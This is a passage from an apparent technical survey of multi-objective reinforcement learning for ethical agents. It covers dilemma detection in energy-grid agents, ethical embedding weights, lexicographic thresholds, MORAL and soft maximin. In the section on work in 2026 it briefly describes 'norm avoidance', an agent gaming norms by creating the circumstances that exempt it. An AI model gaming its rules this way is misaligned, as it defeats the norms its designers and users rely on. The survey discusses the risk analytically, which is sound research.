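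A pluralist, who believes that there are several basic values and no master value behind them, is most likely to reject completeness. A pluralist who keeps the other conditions can consider a range of weights and call one policy better than another only when it is better under all of them. Neither A nor C is better than B under every possible weight, so B is permissible if only these three policies are available. But the coin toss is better than B under every weight, so a pluralist who wants B when the toss is also available must reject another condition too.

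Some pluralists would reject continuity because they think no chance of greater comfort can make up for even a small risk of violating a right. Others could reject the first assumption, because people often have preferences about gambles but sustainability does not. A designer who averages sustainability scores therefore has to decide how much risk to sustainability is acceptable.

### Virtues and reasons

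Ghasemi and Crowley argue that designers should pay more attention to an agent's character. They understand virtues as habits that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. A value vector may not capture these habits, because two policies with the same expected returns in training can behave differently when lying becomes profitable. They would therefore reverse the incentives or replace the agent's partners and check whether its good habits last.

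They would keep a separate reward for each virtue, and Deschamps and colleagues also suggest this use of reward vectors. They would combine it with learning from imperfect human or artificial examples, and with an existing method that pulls the agent towards a template of virtuous behaviour. That method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the total reward and $L$ is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's. In an earlier test inspired by the game *Papers, Please*, a larger $\lambda$ made the agent choose the virtuous action more often. But $\lambda$ is a rate of exchange between reward and virtue, so this part of the proposal brings back a weighted sum. Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether all ethical guidance must eventually become a single reward.

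Their proposed agent would also switch between a virtuous policy and a utilitarian one according to context. It would still face the moral conflict in deciding when to switch, which they hope it can learn from social interaction. The paper is a research plan and reports no experiments of its own.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives the agent explicit reasons instead. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. There may be people on the bridge, whom it could knock into the water, and people already drowning. It decides what to do as follows:

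1. It applies default rules, which lead from facts to duties unless something overrides them. If someone is in the water, it has a duty to rescue them. If someone is on the bridge, it has a duty not to push them off.
2. If it cannot fulfil both duties, it follows a priority order.
3. Separate modules carry out the duties. One blocks actions that would push someone off, and a neural network learns how to perform rescues.
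4. A moral judge, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, corrects the agent when it overlooks a reason or gets a priority wrong, and the agent updates its rules.

Suppose an agent can reach a drowning person in time only by pushing someone else off a bridge. If the duty to rescue and the duty not to push anyone are separate objectives, pushing and waiting are both undominated, so Pareto optimality doesn't choose between them. Ranking the duties by priority decides between them without anyone having to specify how much one duty is worth relative to the other, and people can inspect and correct the ranking. In Dargasz's first tests, a prototype learned its duties from feedback and acted on them.

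The lack of numbers is also a weakness. The rule depends only on whether someone is in the water, so it gives the same duty for one person as for ten unless somebody adds another rule. Dargasz acknowledges that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. The framework also depends on the judge. Dargasz says that an agent that had learned to put rescue first and pushed someone off the bridge to save another person would arguably be reasoning soundly, though many people would say it had learned the wrong priority.

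## Detecting dilemmas and asking the user

Most multi-policy methods require the user to choose a policy before the agent starts work. An agent can instead ask the user when a situation brings its values into conflict. Chaput (2022) built such agents for a simulated energy grid in *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system*. The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* explains the method. In 2023, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin presented a revised version in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*.

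Each agent controls one building, such as a household, an office or a school. It decides how much energy to take from the building's battery, a shared local grid and the national grid. Its objectives are four moral values: well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. Separate "judging agents" use arguments to score its behaviour on each value.

The agent first learns a range of useful actions in simulation, and these then stay fixed. Once deployed, it checks each situation for a dilemma. If it finds one, it asks the user what to do or reuses the answer from a similar situation.

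### Learning actions worth offering

The agent observes eleven quantities, including the hour and the energy available, and each action consists of six numbers. All of these vary continuously, so the agent reduces them to short lists of states and actions using self-organising maps, a type of neural network that groups similar inputs. For each state and action, it stores a Q-value for each moral value. It improves an action by adding random noise to the six numbers and moving towards the altered version if that version performs better.

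With four values, deciding what counts as better requires a rule. Chaput uses five exploration profiles, each with a different weighted sum for judging improvements. One gives every value a weight of 0.25. The other four each give one value a weight of 0.9 and the rest about 0.033. Because the small weights are not zero, a change from (0.8, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) counts as an improvement even under the profile that favours the first value. Gains on the other values can still outweigh a small loss on the favoured one, although Chaput and colleagues say they cannot. A loss of 0.01 on the favoured value lowers the weighted sum by 0.009, while gains of 0.1 on each of the other three raise it by about 0.01.

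The weights guide only exploration, and the user never sees them. They still affect what the user can choose, because a weighted sum tends to steer exploration away from compromises like policy B. Chaput acknowledges that the five profiles may leave gaps and suggests that a curiosity-driven agent could search more widely.

The agent also has to try the actions about equally often, or it may report conflicts that do not exist. Suppose it has tried one action many times and values it at (0.8, 0.7), and has tried another only once and values it at (1, 0.3). The two appear to conflict, but if the second action is really worth (0.75, 0.3), the first dominates it and the agent does not need to ask the user. During training, the agent therefore always picks the action it has tried least in the current state. Compared with random selection, this reduced the average standard deviation in the number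 of tries from 2.4 to 0.4.

### Why the first definition failed

Chaput started from Vincent Bonnemains's definition of a dilemma as a situation with at least two possible decisions, all of them unsatisfactory. In Chaput's first version, an action was unsatisfactory if another action scored higher on at least one value. A situation was therefore a dilemma whenever it had more than one non-dominated action.

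In the first experiments, every situation met this condition. An action worth (0.900001, 0, 0, 0) is not dominated by one worth (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9), because it is better on the first value by 0.000001. The profiles also use different criteria, so their best actions rarely dominate each other.

The problem grows with the number of values. In the 2023 experiments, the agent compared 45 actions, nine from each profile, and an average of 16 were non-dominated. If the scores had been random and independent, the average would have been about 18, and the chance that one action was best on all four values would have been about 1 in 91,000. Finding several non-dominated actions is therefore very weak evidence that a situation deserves a person's attention.

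### A threshold for each value

Chaput's repair is to ask whether any action is good enough. The user sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each moral value, and the agent compares each Q-value with a theoretical maximum. An action $a$ in state $s$ is acceptable if

$$\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{Q_k^{\max}(s,a)} \ge \zeta_k \quad \text{for every moral value } k$$

where $\zeta_k$ is the threshold for value $k$. A dilemma is a situation in which no action on the Pareto front is acceptable.

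The maximum is necessary because Q-values in this system grow with training, so a Q-value of 6 can't be judged by itself. It would be good after 5,000 steps, when the maximum might be about 7, but mediocre after 10,000 steps, when the maximum might be about 11. The agent calculates the maximum by updating a second table in the same way as the first, but with a perfect reward of 1 every time.

Tassella and colleagues give an example with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.75. If the maximum is 10 on both values, an action worth (8.5, 8) reaches 85% and 80% of the maximum, so it is acceptable and the agent can take it without asking. In the earlier example, if the maximum is 1 and every threshold is 0.8, the action worth 0.9 on every value is acceptable, and the other action no longer creates a dilemma.

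The agent still builds the Pareto front from the raw Q-values, which can cause errors when profiles have had different amounts of practice in similar situations. Suppose one action scores 6 out of 7 on every value and another scores 6.5 out of 11. The second dominates the first, although it reaches only 59% of its maximum and the first reaches 86%. With thresholds of 80%, only the first action is acceptable, but it is not on the front, so the agent reports a dilemma under the thesis's definition. Under the 2023 definition, the agent checks every proposed action and so avoids this error.

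In the 2023 version, Chaput and colleagues also let users set alternative sets of thresholds. For example, a user can accept at least 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology with only 50% on well-being. This lets users specify when a high score on one value can make up for a lower score on another.

Thresholds detect a lack of acceptable actions, which is not always a moral conflict. With thresholds of 80%, the agent would report a dilemma if one action reached 70% on all four values and dominated every other action, even though there would be no trade-off to settle. If two actions reach (100%, 80%) and (80%, 100%), the agent reports no dilemma because both are acceptable, even though somemight care which it takes. It takes the acceptable action with the highest total Q-value, which weights all the values equally.

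### Grouping similar dilemmas

Asking the user about every dilemma would defeat the purpose of automation, so the agent needs a way to detect when an earlier answer still applies. A choice made at 2:00 a.m. probably still applies at 2:01, but perhaps not at 7:00.

Chaput first tried to group situations automatically. Each of the five profiles had its own map of states, and two situations belonged to the same context if they fell into the same state on all five maps. In a run of 10,000 steps with 144 states per map, this produced 1,826 contexts, more than half of which occurred only once. The user would have had to answer a question roughly once every five or six steps. A clustering algorithm did no better, because it kept creating new groups.

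In the final design, the user defines the contexts. When a new dilemma arises, the interface shows sliders for the lower and upper limits of every observation. The user sets the limits and picks an action, and the agent repeats that action in any later dilemma that falls within those limits. For example, a household could choose comfort on cold nights and affordability during the day.

With automatic contexts, the agent had the same actions with the same Q-values whenever all five maps agreed, so an action chosen from the Pareto front stayed on it. Contexts drawn by a user lose this guarantee because they can cover many different states, and a stored action may be dominated in some of them. Neither version of the algorithm checks for this.

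To shorten the list of options, the agent removes dominated actions and then any action whose six numbers are all within 3% of another's. It compares what the actions do rather than how they score, since two actions with similar scores may still matter differently to the user. In early tests, this cut a maximum of 16 to 20 actions to about 4 to 6. In the 2023 experiment, removing dominated actions left 5 to 28 of the 45 actions, and the second filter left 2 to 7, with an average of 4.

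### Forty-two questions in 10,000 steps

Chaput tested the system by acting as its user. Over 10,000 steps, the agent asked him 42 questions, mostly in the first 50 steps. His first context applied only to the unusual starting conditions, but the second covered about 400 later dilemmas and the third about 800. The 2023 paper also reports 42 questions, with one of its authors as the user, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

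The reduction from 1,826 to 42 questions is large, but its size depends on how broadly the user defines the contexts. A user who set every slider to its full range would have to answer only once. The reduction shows that the agent can reuse answers, but not that the reused answers are right. A better test would show the user a sample of the dilemmas that the agent settled alone and ask whether it chose correctly.

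The agent classified all 10,000 steps as dilemmas. Chaput says that his thresholds may have been too high and describes this result as a worst case, since lower thresholds would have meant fewer questions. Because the agent never identified an ordinary situation, the experiment did not test whether it can tell dilemmas from ordinary situations.

The chapter also describes three simulated users. A "flexible ecologist" maximises sustainability among the actions that keep well-being above a threshold, and an "activist ecologist" does the reverse. The third favours affordability by day and well-being by night. These rules could have tested whether the agent follows a known preference, but the chapter reports no results for them. Chaput and colleagues say that studies with several non-expert users are still needed.

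### Choosing actions without choosing a policy

The agent compares actions within a state, not whole policies, so its choices can together produce a dominated result, as in the earlier example of waiting and then following B. Using several profiles adds another problem. Each profile's Q-values are calculated as if the agent will go on to take the actions that rank highest under that profile, but in use the agent follows the user's choices.

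In that example, waiting is worth (1, 5) under a profile that favours sustainability, because policy A would follow in the evening. Under a profile that favours comfort, policy C would follow, and waiting is worth (4, 2). Preheating is worth (3, 3). A household might choose to wait because it sees (4, 2), but if its stored rule selects B in the evening, it gets (2, 3), which preheating dominates.

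The filter can make this harder to notice. Waiting is the same physical action in both profiles, so the agent removes one of the two entries and the household sees only one forecast. The threshold test has the same weakness, because an action may be acceptable only if it is followed by choices that the household will not make.

The risk is small if an action has little effect on the future, but it is larger for a building with a battery, which can't use the same energy twice. The interface could reduce the risk by showing which later actions each forecast assumes, or the agent could recalculate its Q-values using the user's stored choices.

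### Why not learn a set of policies?

Chaput and colleagues object mainly to asking people for weights. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, another chapter of the thesis, questions how an ordinary user could tell the difference between weights of (0.33, 0.67) and (0.4, 0.6). A small change in the weights may leave the agent's behaviour unchanged or alter it completely. Preferences also depend on circumstances, so a household would have to foresee every context and give weights for each. Even then, the agent might have to work out a new policy at almost every step.

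These are good reasons not to ask a household for weights, but they don't rule out Pareto Q-learning, which lets a user pick a value vector directly. Neither the 2023 paper nor the thesis's review of multi-objective methods discusses that algorithm. In a later survey, Deschamps and colleagues, including Chaput and Matignon, write that a Pareto set can be too large to compute and that choosing from it is difficult, especially with more than three objectives, when the front is hard to draw. Both problems apply to Pareto Q-learning.

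The first reason is strong in this case. Pareto Q-learning was designed for tasks that end, while a building needs energy indefinitely. The other buildings' behaviour also makes transitions unpredictable, so the sets of vectors could grow very quickly, even though the table would have a manageable 1,296 entries (144 states times nine actions). The second reason also applies to Chaput's system, whose users compare options on four values, though they usually see only about four options.

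The argument from context is partly right. A policy can already depend on the season, so a Pareto set could include one that favours warmth in winter and sustainability in summer. But its value vector would show the total comfort, not when the household gets it. For someone who cannot stand the cold, one policy could therefore be much better than another with the same vector. Asking that person about a particular winter evening gives them information the vector leaves out.

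The agent's final behaviour depends on the user's preferences, so Chaput and colleagues do not rely on hypervolume to validate their method. They do use it to measure the range of options available before the user chooses. They generated 20 random sets of weights and had an agent follow each for 10,000 steps. The hypervolume, measured from the reference point (0, 0, 0, 0), was 0.103 out of a possible 1, which they consider low and attribute to limited exploration.

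Environmental sustainability may explain most of the low hypervolume. All 20 policies scored about 0.2 on it, so even perfect scores on the other three values would have given a hypervolume of only about 0.2. The agent could have explored badly, or the simulated grid could have made sustainability hard to achieve. Either way, a user who set a high threshold for sustainability would probably face constant dilemmas.

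### The burden on users and their neighbours

Chaput recommends setting thresholds too high rather than too low. The agent then asks too often, but a person makes the decision, whereas thresholds that are too low let the agent settle some real dilemmas without telling anyone. This is reasonable as long as the person considers each question carefully. Someone tired of questions might define very broad contexts, and the agent would then repeat a hasty choice many times.

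Users need to know what the agent can achieve before they can set sensible thresholds. But Chaput warns that this knowledge could also lead them to lower their standards to whatever the agent can do. He suggests learning the thresholds from dilemmas that users have already settled, which would spare them from choosing percentages. Timing is another problem, since users won't want to be woken at night to settle a dilemma. The agent could take a default action and ask about it later, but the user would then have no say in the first case.

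Tassella and colleagues compare three ways of settling a dilemma. The user can choose an action each time, which is simple to build but takes the most effort from the user. The user can state general preferences in advance, such as an order of priority, which takes less effort later but requires foresight. Or the system can infer preferences from questionnaires or from the user's daily life, which takes the least effort but may be intrusive and is perhaps not yet possible.

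A considered preference can still rest on a mistake. Someone who wants to protect the environment might decide to take the train instead of flying for trips under 300 km, without realising that their longer flights do more harm. An adviser could calculate the effect of each rule and show what would have happened under another choice. This would help more than storing the original answer, but it would require more from the user.

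One person's thresholds can affect other people. The buildings share a grid, and equity is one of the four values, so a household that sets its equity threshold to zero is deciding how much its neighbours' interests count. Tassella and colleagues say that society might object to a user who is satisfied with 0% on ecology. The residents could agree on minimum thresholds, which each household could raise but not lower. They would then have to settle some of the conflict before any agent asked about it.

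### Work in 2026

The judging agents in Chaput's system come from the AJAR framework. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) extends AJAR into a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which advisers argue on behalf of several stakeholders about whether a norm applies in the current context. A learning agent then tries to complete its task while following the norms that apply. The context therefore depends on reasons that people can inspect, rather than on limits set by one user.

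This moves some of the burden from the user to the designer, who has to write down the norms and their exceptions. Because this is difficult, Alcaraz also proposes an algorithm that extracts the arguments from data. The thesis also describes a risk called norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms, for example by bringing about the circumstances that exempt it from one. Chaput's agents stop learning before people use them, so they can't learn to do this during use, but they also can't adapt if the grid changes. Chaput suggests retraining them regularly or letting them continue to learn.

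Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, try to make it easier to learn policies for preferences that are not weighted sums. They train several policies at once, each for a different utility function, and let them share experience. Each policy is trained to maximize its average utility, taking into account the rewards collected so far. The method could prepare policies for several types of household, including ones that judge each day separately.

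However, the proof that it works requires utility to change gradually. If utility changes by at most $K$ times any change in the returns, then $\gamma K$ must be less than 1, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A utility equal to the worse of two values meets this condition, but a strict threshold like Chaput's does not, because a tiny change in the return can turn an unacceptable result into an acceptable one. A designer would have to smooth the threshold and would still need to find out which utility functions the households have.

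## Reducing the set to one policy: fixed moral priorities and learned weights

An agent can ask the user about each dilemma as it arises. Other methods settle the trade-off before the agent acts, so nobody has to choose from a set of policies. A designer can rank the values or choose a formula that balances them, or the agent can learn weights from people's judgements. The drawback is that people may commit to a trade-off before they know the alternatives.

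### Ethical embedding

A designer may want an agent to behave ethically even if it then does worse at its ordinary task. A weighted sum of the ethical and task rewards can enforce this if the weight on ethics is large enough. A designer who guesses the weight may set it too low, and the agent will then misbehave whenever that increases the weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how to calculate the smallest weight that works. They call this ethical embedding.

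The agent has an individual objective, which is its ordinary task, and an ethical one. It maximises

$$V_0 + w_e\,(V_N + V_E)$$

where $V_0$ is the individual return, $V_N$ is the total of its penalties for breaking norms, $V_E$ is its total reward for praiseworthy actions, and $w_e$ is the ethical weight. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible value of both $V_N$ and $V_E$. The goal is the ethical policy with the highest individual return.

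In the home-energy example, let sustainability be the individual objective and let comfort stand in for the ethical one. A then scores $4 + w_e$, B scores $2 + 2w_e$ and C scores $1 + 4w_e$. The algorithm first finds the policies that are best for some positive ethical weight, which are A and C. It then compares C, which has the highest ethical value, with A, which has the next highest of the two. C scores higher than A once the weight exceeds 1. Comparing C with B instead would give a threshold of 0.5, which is too low because A still beats both at a weight of 0.6.

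The main theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight on the ethical objective exists if the problem is finite and has at least one ethical policy. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each unethical one falls short on the ethical objective. A large enough weight makes each shortfall outweigh anything the policy gains on the individual objective.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with the Public Civility Game, in which garbage blocks an agent's path and another agent is nearby. The first agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 for every other step. On the ethical objective, it earns 10 for pushing the garbage into a bin and loses 10 for throwing it at the other agent.

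| Policy | Individual return | Ethical return | Ethical weights for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage anywhere | 4.67 | −5 | Below 0.52 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Take the garbage to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | Above 0.7 |

With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary Q-learning agent settled on the third policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes. This result agrees with the theorem, but it comes from one small game designed as an illustration.

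The weight depends on the scale of the ethical rewards, so a weight of 0.7 doesn't mean that civility matters less than speed. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses the same game with ethical rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10. With those rewards, the same three policies would require a weight above 7.

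In the 2022 paper, the designer defines the ethical rewards by writing norms that prohibit, permit or oblige particular actions, and by rating how praiseworthy actions are on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent receives a reward of −1 for breaking a norm and a reward equal to the rating for a praiseworthy action. Norms and praise are separate because some good actions, such as charity, go beyond duty.

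Adding praise and norm penalties together is safe only if one policy is best on both. Suppose the agent can earn 1 unit of praise while obeying every norm, or 3 units by breaking one norm, with a penalty of 1. The totals are 1 and 2, so a large ethical weight would make the agent break the norm. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because no policy is best on both and so none meets its definition of ethical. A designer who failed to check this could end up with an agent that breaks rules to earn praise.

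Because of the same condition, the method can put ethics ahead of the agent's task but can't settle a conflict between two moral values. If comfort and sustainability are both moral values, A is best on one and C on the other, so again no policy is ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues deliberately set such dilemmas aside. They cite Stuart Russell's argument that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That argument may excuse the choice, but it doesn't show that the designer should make it instead of the people affected.

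Ethical embedding also requires finding a set of policies, because it computes part of the convex coverage set. By the time the method has determined the weight, it has also found the ethical policy. Beyond that policy, it provides a reward from which any ordinary agent can learn. The designer could still show people the partial set. In the Civility Game, this would show that using the bin lowers individual return by 0.84 compared with merely not hitting anyone.

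### Enough of one value, then the next

A strict priority on comfort selects C even if the household would be content with less. Thresholded lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives but sets a threshold for each one except the last, beyond which further gains don't count. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies by $\min(V_1, \tau_1)$, where $\tau_1$ is the threshold on the most important objective. If two policies tie, they are compared on the next objective.

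With a comfort threshold of 2, A counts as 1 and both B and C count as 2, so sustainability breaks the tie in favour of B. Any threshold above 1 and up to 2 selects B, without anyone specifying how much comfort a unit of sustainability is worth. But at a threshold of 2.1 the agent chooses C, which halves sustainability because B is 0.1 short on comfort. A household that sets the threshold without seeing the options would not know this. If the agent may randomise and only averages count, it can also do better than B by following A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise, which gives (2, 3).

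A user can instead specify slack, which is how far an objective may fall below its best achievable level. Tercan and Prabhu contrast a slack of "at most 20% slower than the fastest route" with a fixed limit of "within 30 minutes". Slack is easier to set for someone who doesn't know what is achievable. Li and Czarnecki used it for simulated city driving in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

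The usual learning algorithm, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, applies the ordering to Q-values in each state. It has no convergence guarantee, and it fails in some common situations:

- The agent may earn rewards on the first objective along the way. Q-values cover only the future, so an agent with a daily comfort threshold of 2 that has already earned 1.5 by the evening will still try to earn 2 more. If it has earned −1, it will stop at 2 and finish the day with 1.
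- The first objective may be to reach a goal, with the second concerning the route. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the threshold is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9. Only the final step is worth 10, so everywhere else the agent tries to increase the first objective and ignores the route. Without discounting, every action from which the goal remains reachable is worth 10, so the agent can avoid bad squares forever and never arrive.

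The second failure didn't appear in earlier tests on Deep Sea Treasure. Tercan and Prabhu attribute this to the second objective in that environment, saving time, which pushes the agent to finish anyway.

Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, using returns from whole episodes. It improves the first objective until that objective reaches its threshold, then improves the second, changing direction if this would harm the first. Suppose the first objective improves fastest in the direction (1, 0) and the second in the direction (−1, 1). Moving along (0, 1) improves the second and, for a very small step, leaves the first unchanged. Real steps are larger and can still reduce the first objective, so the method tilts the direction slightly towards (1, 0).

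In a maze where the first objective was to avoid bad squares, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of episodes. In another maze, where the first objective was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 runs did. Tercan and Prabhu chose these tasks because thresholded Q-learning fails on them, so these results are progress. But the method would need to be much more reliable before a designer could depend on it to protect a moral priority.

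*LPPG-RL* (2025) also projects the direction of each update. Its example is a car that must put avoiding collisions first, then keeping its lane, then regulating its speed. It argues that extreme weights waste experience and don't guarantee that the higher priorities hold. This doesn't necessarily contradict the ethical embedding theorem, which assumes a finite problem and an agent that finds the exact optimum, because a neural network may not find it. *LexiSafe* (2026) ranks safety above reward in offline learning, where the agent learns from recorded data.

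Dornheim's (2022) *gTLO* method trains one network that takes the thresholds as an input, so a user can change them later without retraining. He tested it on an image-based Deep Sea Treasure and on a metal-forming process. With this method, rewards that have thresholds should still arrive only at the end of an episode.

### MORAL: learning the weights from comparisons

People may find it easier to demonstrate good behaviour or compare two examples than to write rewards and thresholds. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, combine both kinds of information. Their method first infers a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. It does this by training a policy to imitate the expert and a second network to tell the two apart. It then learns how to weight these rewards:

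1. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, none of them negative.
2. It trains the agent using the average weights under this distribution.
3. It shows a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better. It picks a pair for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.
4. It updates the distribution and returns to the second step.

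The update assumes that for weights $\mathbf{w}$, a person prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i}}{e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_i} + e^{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_j}}$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ and $\mathbf{r}_j$ are their total reward vectors. The person can therefore make mistakes, but is less likely to when the difference is large.

In the first test, Emergency, the agent has 75 steps on a 6 × 6 grid to rescue up to six people and fight a fire. Peschl and colleagues wrote the fire reward by hand and inferred the rescue reward from 50 demonstrations. The simulated user always preferred saving more people and used firefighting to break ties. After 25 comparisons, the MORAL agent saved an average of 5.76 people and fought the fire for 40 steps. A method that learns one reward from comparisons alone saved 5.62 people and fought the fire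 for 12 steps, with 1,000 comparisons and twice as much training. MORAL's advantage comes partly from the demonstrations and the handwritten reward, which the other method lacked.

In the second test, Delivery, the agent has 50 steps on a 16 × 16 grid to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles without breaking vases. One expert demonstrated helping and another cleaning, and both avoided the vases. Simulated users asked for different ratios of deliveries, help and cleaning, and most of the trained policies came close to the requested ratio after 25 comparisons.

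Peschl and colleagues also tried to corrupt an agent that used only the two experts' rewards, by always preferring the example with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training continued. Because the weights can't be negative, these preferences could shift the agent's priorities between the experts but couldn't reverse anything both experts agreed on. This protection fails if either expert demonstrates harmful behaviour. It also prevents users from reversing a habit the experts share, even when they have a good reason to reject it.

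Fifty comparisons between randomly chosen pairs gave worse results than 25 well-chosen ones. Accuracy fell sharply when a tenth of the answers were random, but even with three-tenths random, well-chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. All the demonstrations and answers came from software, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work with people.

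The method has a deeper limitation when a household prefers B. Suppose the household says that B is better than both A and C. The first comparison implies that comfort has more than twice the weight of sustainability, and the second implies the reverse. No weights fit both, so the method has to treat the answers as partly mistaken. If the initial distribution treats the objectives alike, the average weights stay equal and A and C both score higher than B, so the agent learns to avoid B even though the household consistently asked for it.

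MORAL can learn from several experts' demonstrations, but it also requires one person to answer comparisons, and those answers decide how much weight each expert gets. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem for whole societies.

### Soft maximin

The maximin rule judges a policy by its worst objective, so it would choose B. But it ignores gains in the other objectives, however large. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) propose softer rules that transform each objective's value $x$ and add up the results. One, called ELA, uses $1 - e^{-x}$ for all values. Another, SFELLA, uses the same formula for zero and negative values but $\ln(x + 1)$ for positive ones.

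These rules penalize losses heavily. Under SFELLA, offsetting a score of −1 on one objective takes a gain of about 4.6 on another, offsetting −2 takes nearly 600, and offsetting −3 takes about 194 million. Under ELA, no gain is worth more than 1, so with two objectives, no gain on one can offset a score of −1 on the other.

For the home-energy agent, the two rules disagree:

| Policy | ELA | SFELLA |
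|---|---|---|
| A | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| B | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| C | 1.61 | 2.30 |

ELA selects B, while SFELLA ranks A and C above B. For positive values, SFELLA gives the same ranking as the product $(V_1 + 1)(V_2 + 1)$, which is a single policy's hypervolume measured from (−1, −1). SFELLA's ranking therefore depends on where the designer puts zero, just as hypervolume depends on its reference point. ELA's choice of B depends on the units. If the designer divides both objectives by ten, ELA also ranks A and C above B.

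Smith and colleagues report that SFELLA learned faster than a thresholded method on three of four tasks and performed equally well in the end. They also compared it with MORE, an earlier rule that ranks policies exactly as ELA does. The two performed similarly in a simple foraging task. When the experimenters added a resource that never ran out, SFELLA collected more of it than MORE did while giving up very little of the original one. SFELLA keeps responding to gains that ELA and MORE almost ignore, which is also why it does not choose B.

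Smith and colleagues prefer these curves to thresholds partly because a designer may not know where to set a threshold, and partly because an objective's importance may fade gradually instead of vanishing at one point. Earlier agents that used thresholds also sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of breaching a safety limit was too high. The paper's argument from human psychology is weaker, because the fact that people tend to mind losses more than they value equal gains doesn't show that an agent should weigh moral values that way.

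*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives smooth versions of maximin and of its opposite, which judges a policy by the objective it does best on. It also outlines how an agent could learn from any continuous, differentiable rule. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies utilities that depend on how often, on average, a policy takes each action in each state. These utilities are concave, so each further gain is worth no more than the last. They can be used to reward imitating an expert or to penalize breaking a safety limit.

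As with other non-linear utilities, the ranking can depend on whether the rule scores average returns or single episodes. ELA ranks the coin toss between A and C above B if it scores the average return (1.84), but not if it scores each day separately (1.61). *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) is about non-linear utility in multi-objective planning and learning.

### Choosing before or after learning

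All four approaches give the user one policy, but they differ in what people have to decide. In the table, the agent can follow only A, B or C.

| Method | What people decide | Can it select B? | If preferences change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | Norms, praiseworthy actions and which objective comes first | No | Find a new weight and retrain |
| Thresholded ordering | The order of the values and a threshold for all but the last | Yes | Retrain, unless the thresholds are an input |
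| MORAL | Demonstrations and comparisons | No | Ask more questions and continue training |
| Soft maximin | The curve, the zero points and the units | Yes with ELA, no with SFELLA | Usually retrain |

MORAL's update gives old and new answers equal influence, so a user who has changed their mind may need to answer many questions before the agent adjusts.

Choosing the trade-off before training reduces the training needed only if there are few preferences to cover. Dornheim cites a study by Castelletti and colleagues in which a method that learned for all preferences together used less experience than separate runs when there were more than five preferences.

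Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, give an example of preferences that change during use. They trained a traffic-light agent to minimise the number of stops, and it learned to keep the light green for one road forever. Cars on the other road stopped once and never moved again. Drivers who had wanted few stops for environmental reasons would probably change their preference if they were stuck there.

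They therefore trained a separate network for each objective and let approaching drivers vote every five seconds. The system rescales each network's Q-values to between 0 and 1, weights them by the votes and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose 70% of drivers vote to minimise stops and 30% vote to minimise waiting. The rescaled values for the two possible actions are 0.6 and 0.4 from the stops network, and 0.1 and 0.9 from the waiting network. The weighted totals are 0.45 and 0.55, so the second action wins, although the first would win under majority voting. The minority prevails because the two actions' values differ more for waiting than for stops.

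Korecki and colleagues report better overall results for speed, stops and waiting. But the rescaling depends on the units, since measuring waiting in seconds instead of minutes would make the waiting network's ratings more extreme. Each network's ratings are also computed as if its own objective will govern every later decision, a problem Chaput's profiles shared.

People can fix some priorities before learning and decide on others afterward. For example, a household that is sure it needs a comfort of at least 2 can impose that limit first, which rules out A. It can then compare B and C and decide whether the extra comfort is worth the loss of sustainability.

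## Pareto and hypervolume methods in training language models

A language model can be an agent too. The prompt is its starting state, each word it writes is an action, and its policy is the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer and gives each response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise that score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

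With several reward models, each response gets a vector of scores. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wants help lowering their taxes. Advice to evade taxes is helpful but harmful, while advice to move to a low-tax country is harmless but unrealistic for most people. A developer can train the model on a weighted sum of the scores, but then every user gets the developer's trade-off, and changing it requires another round of training.

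### Averaging the parameters of several models

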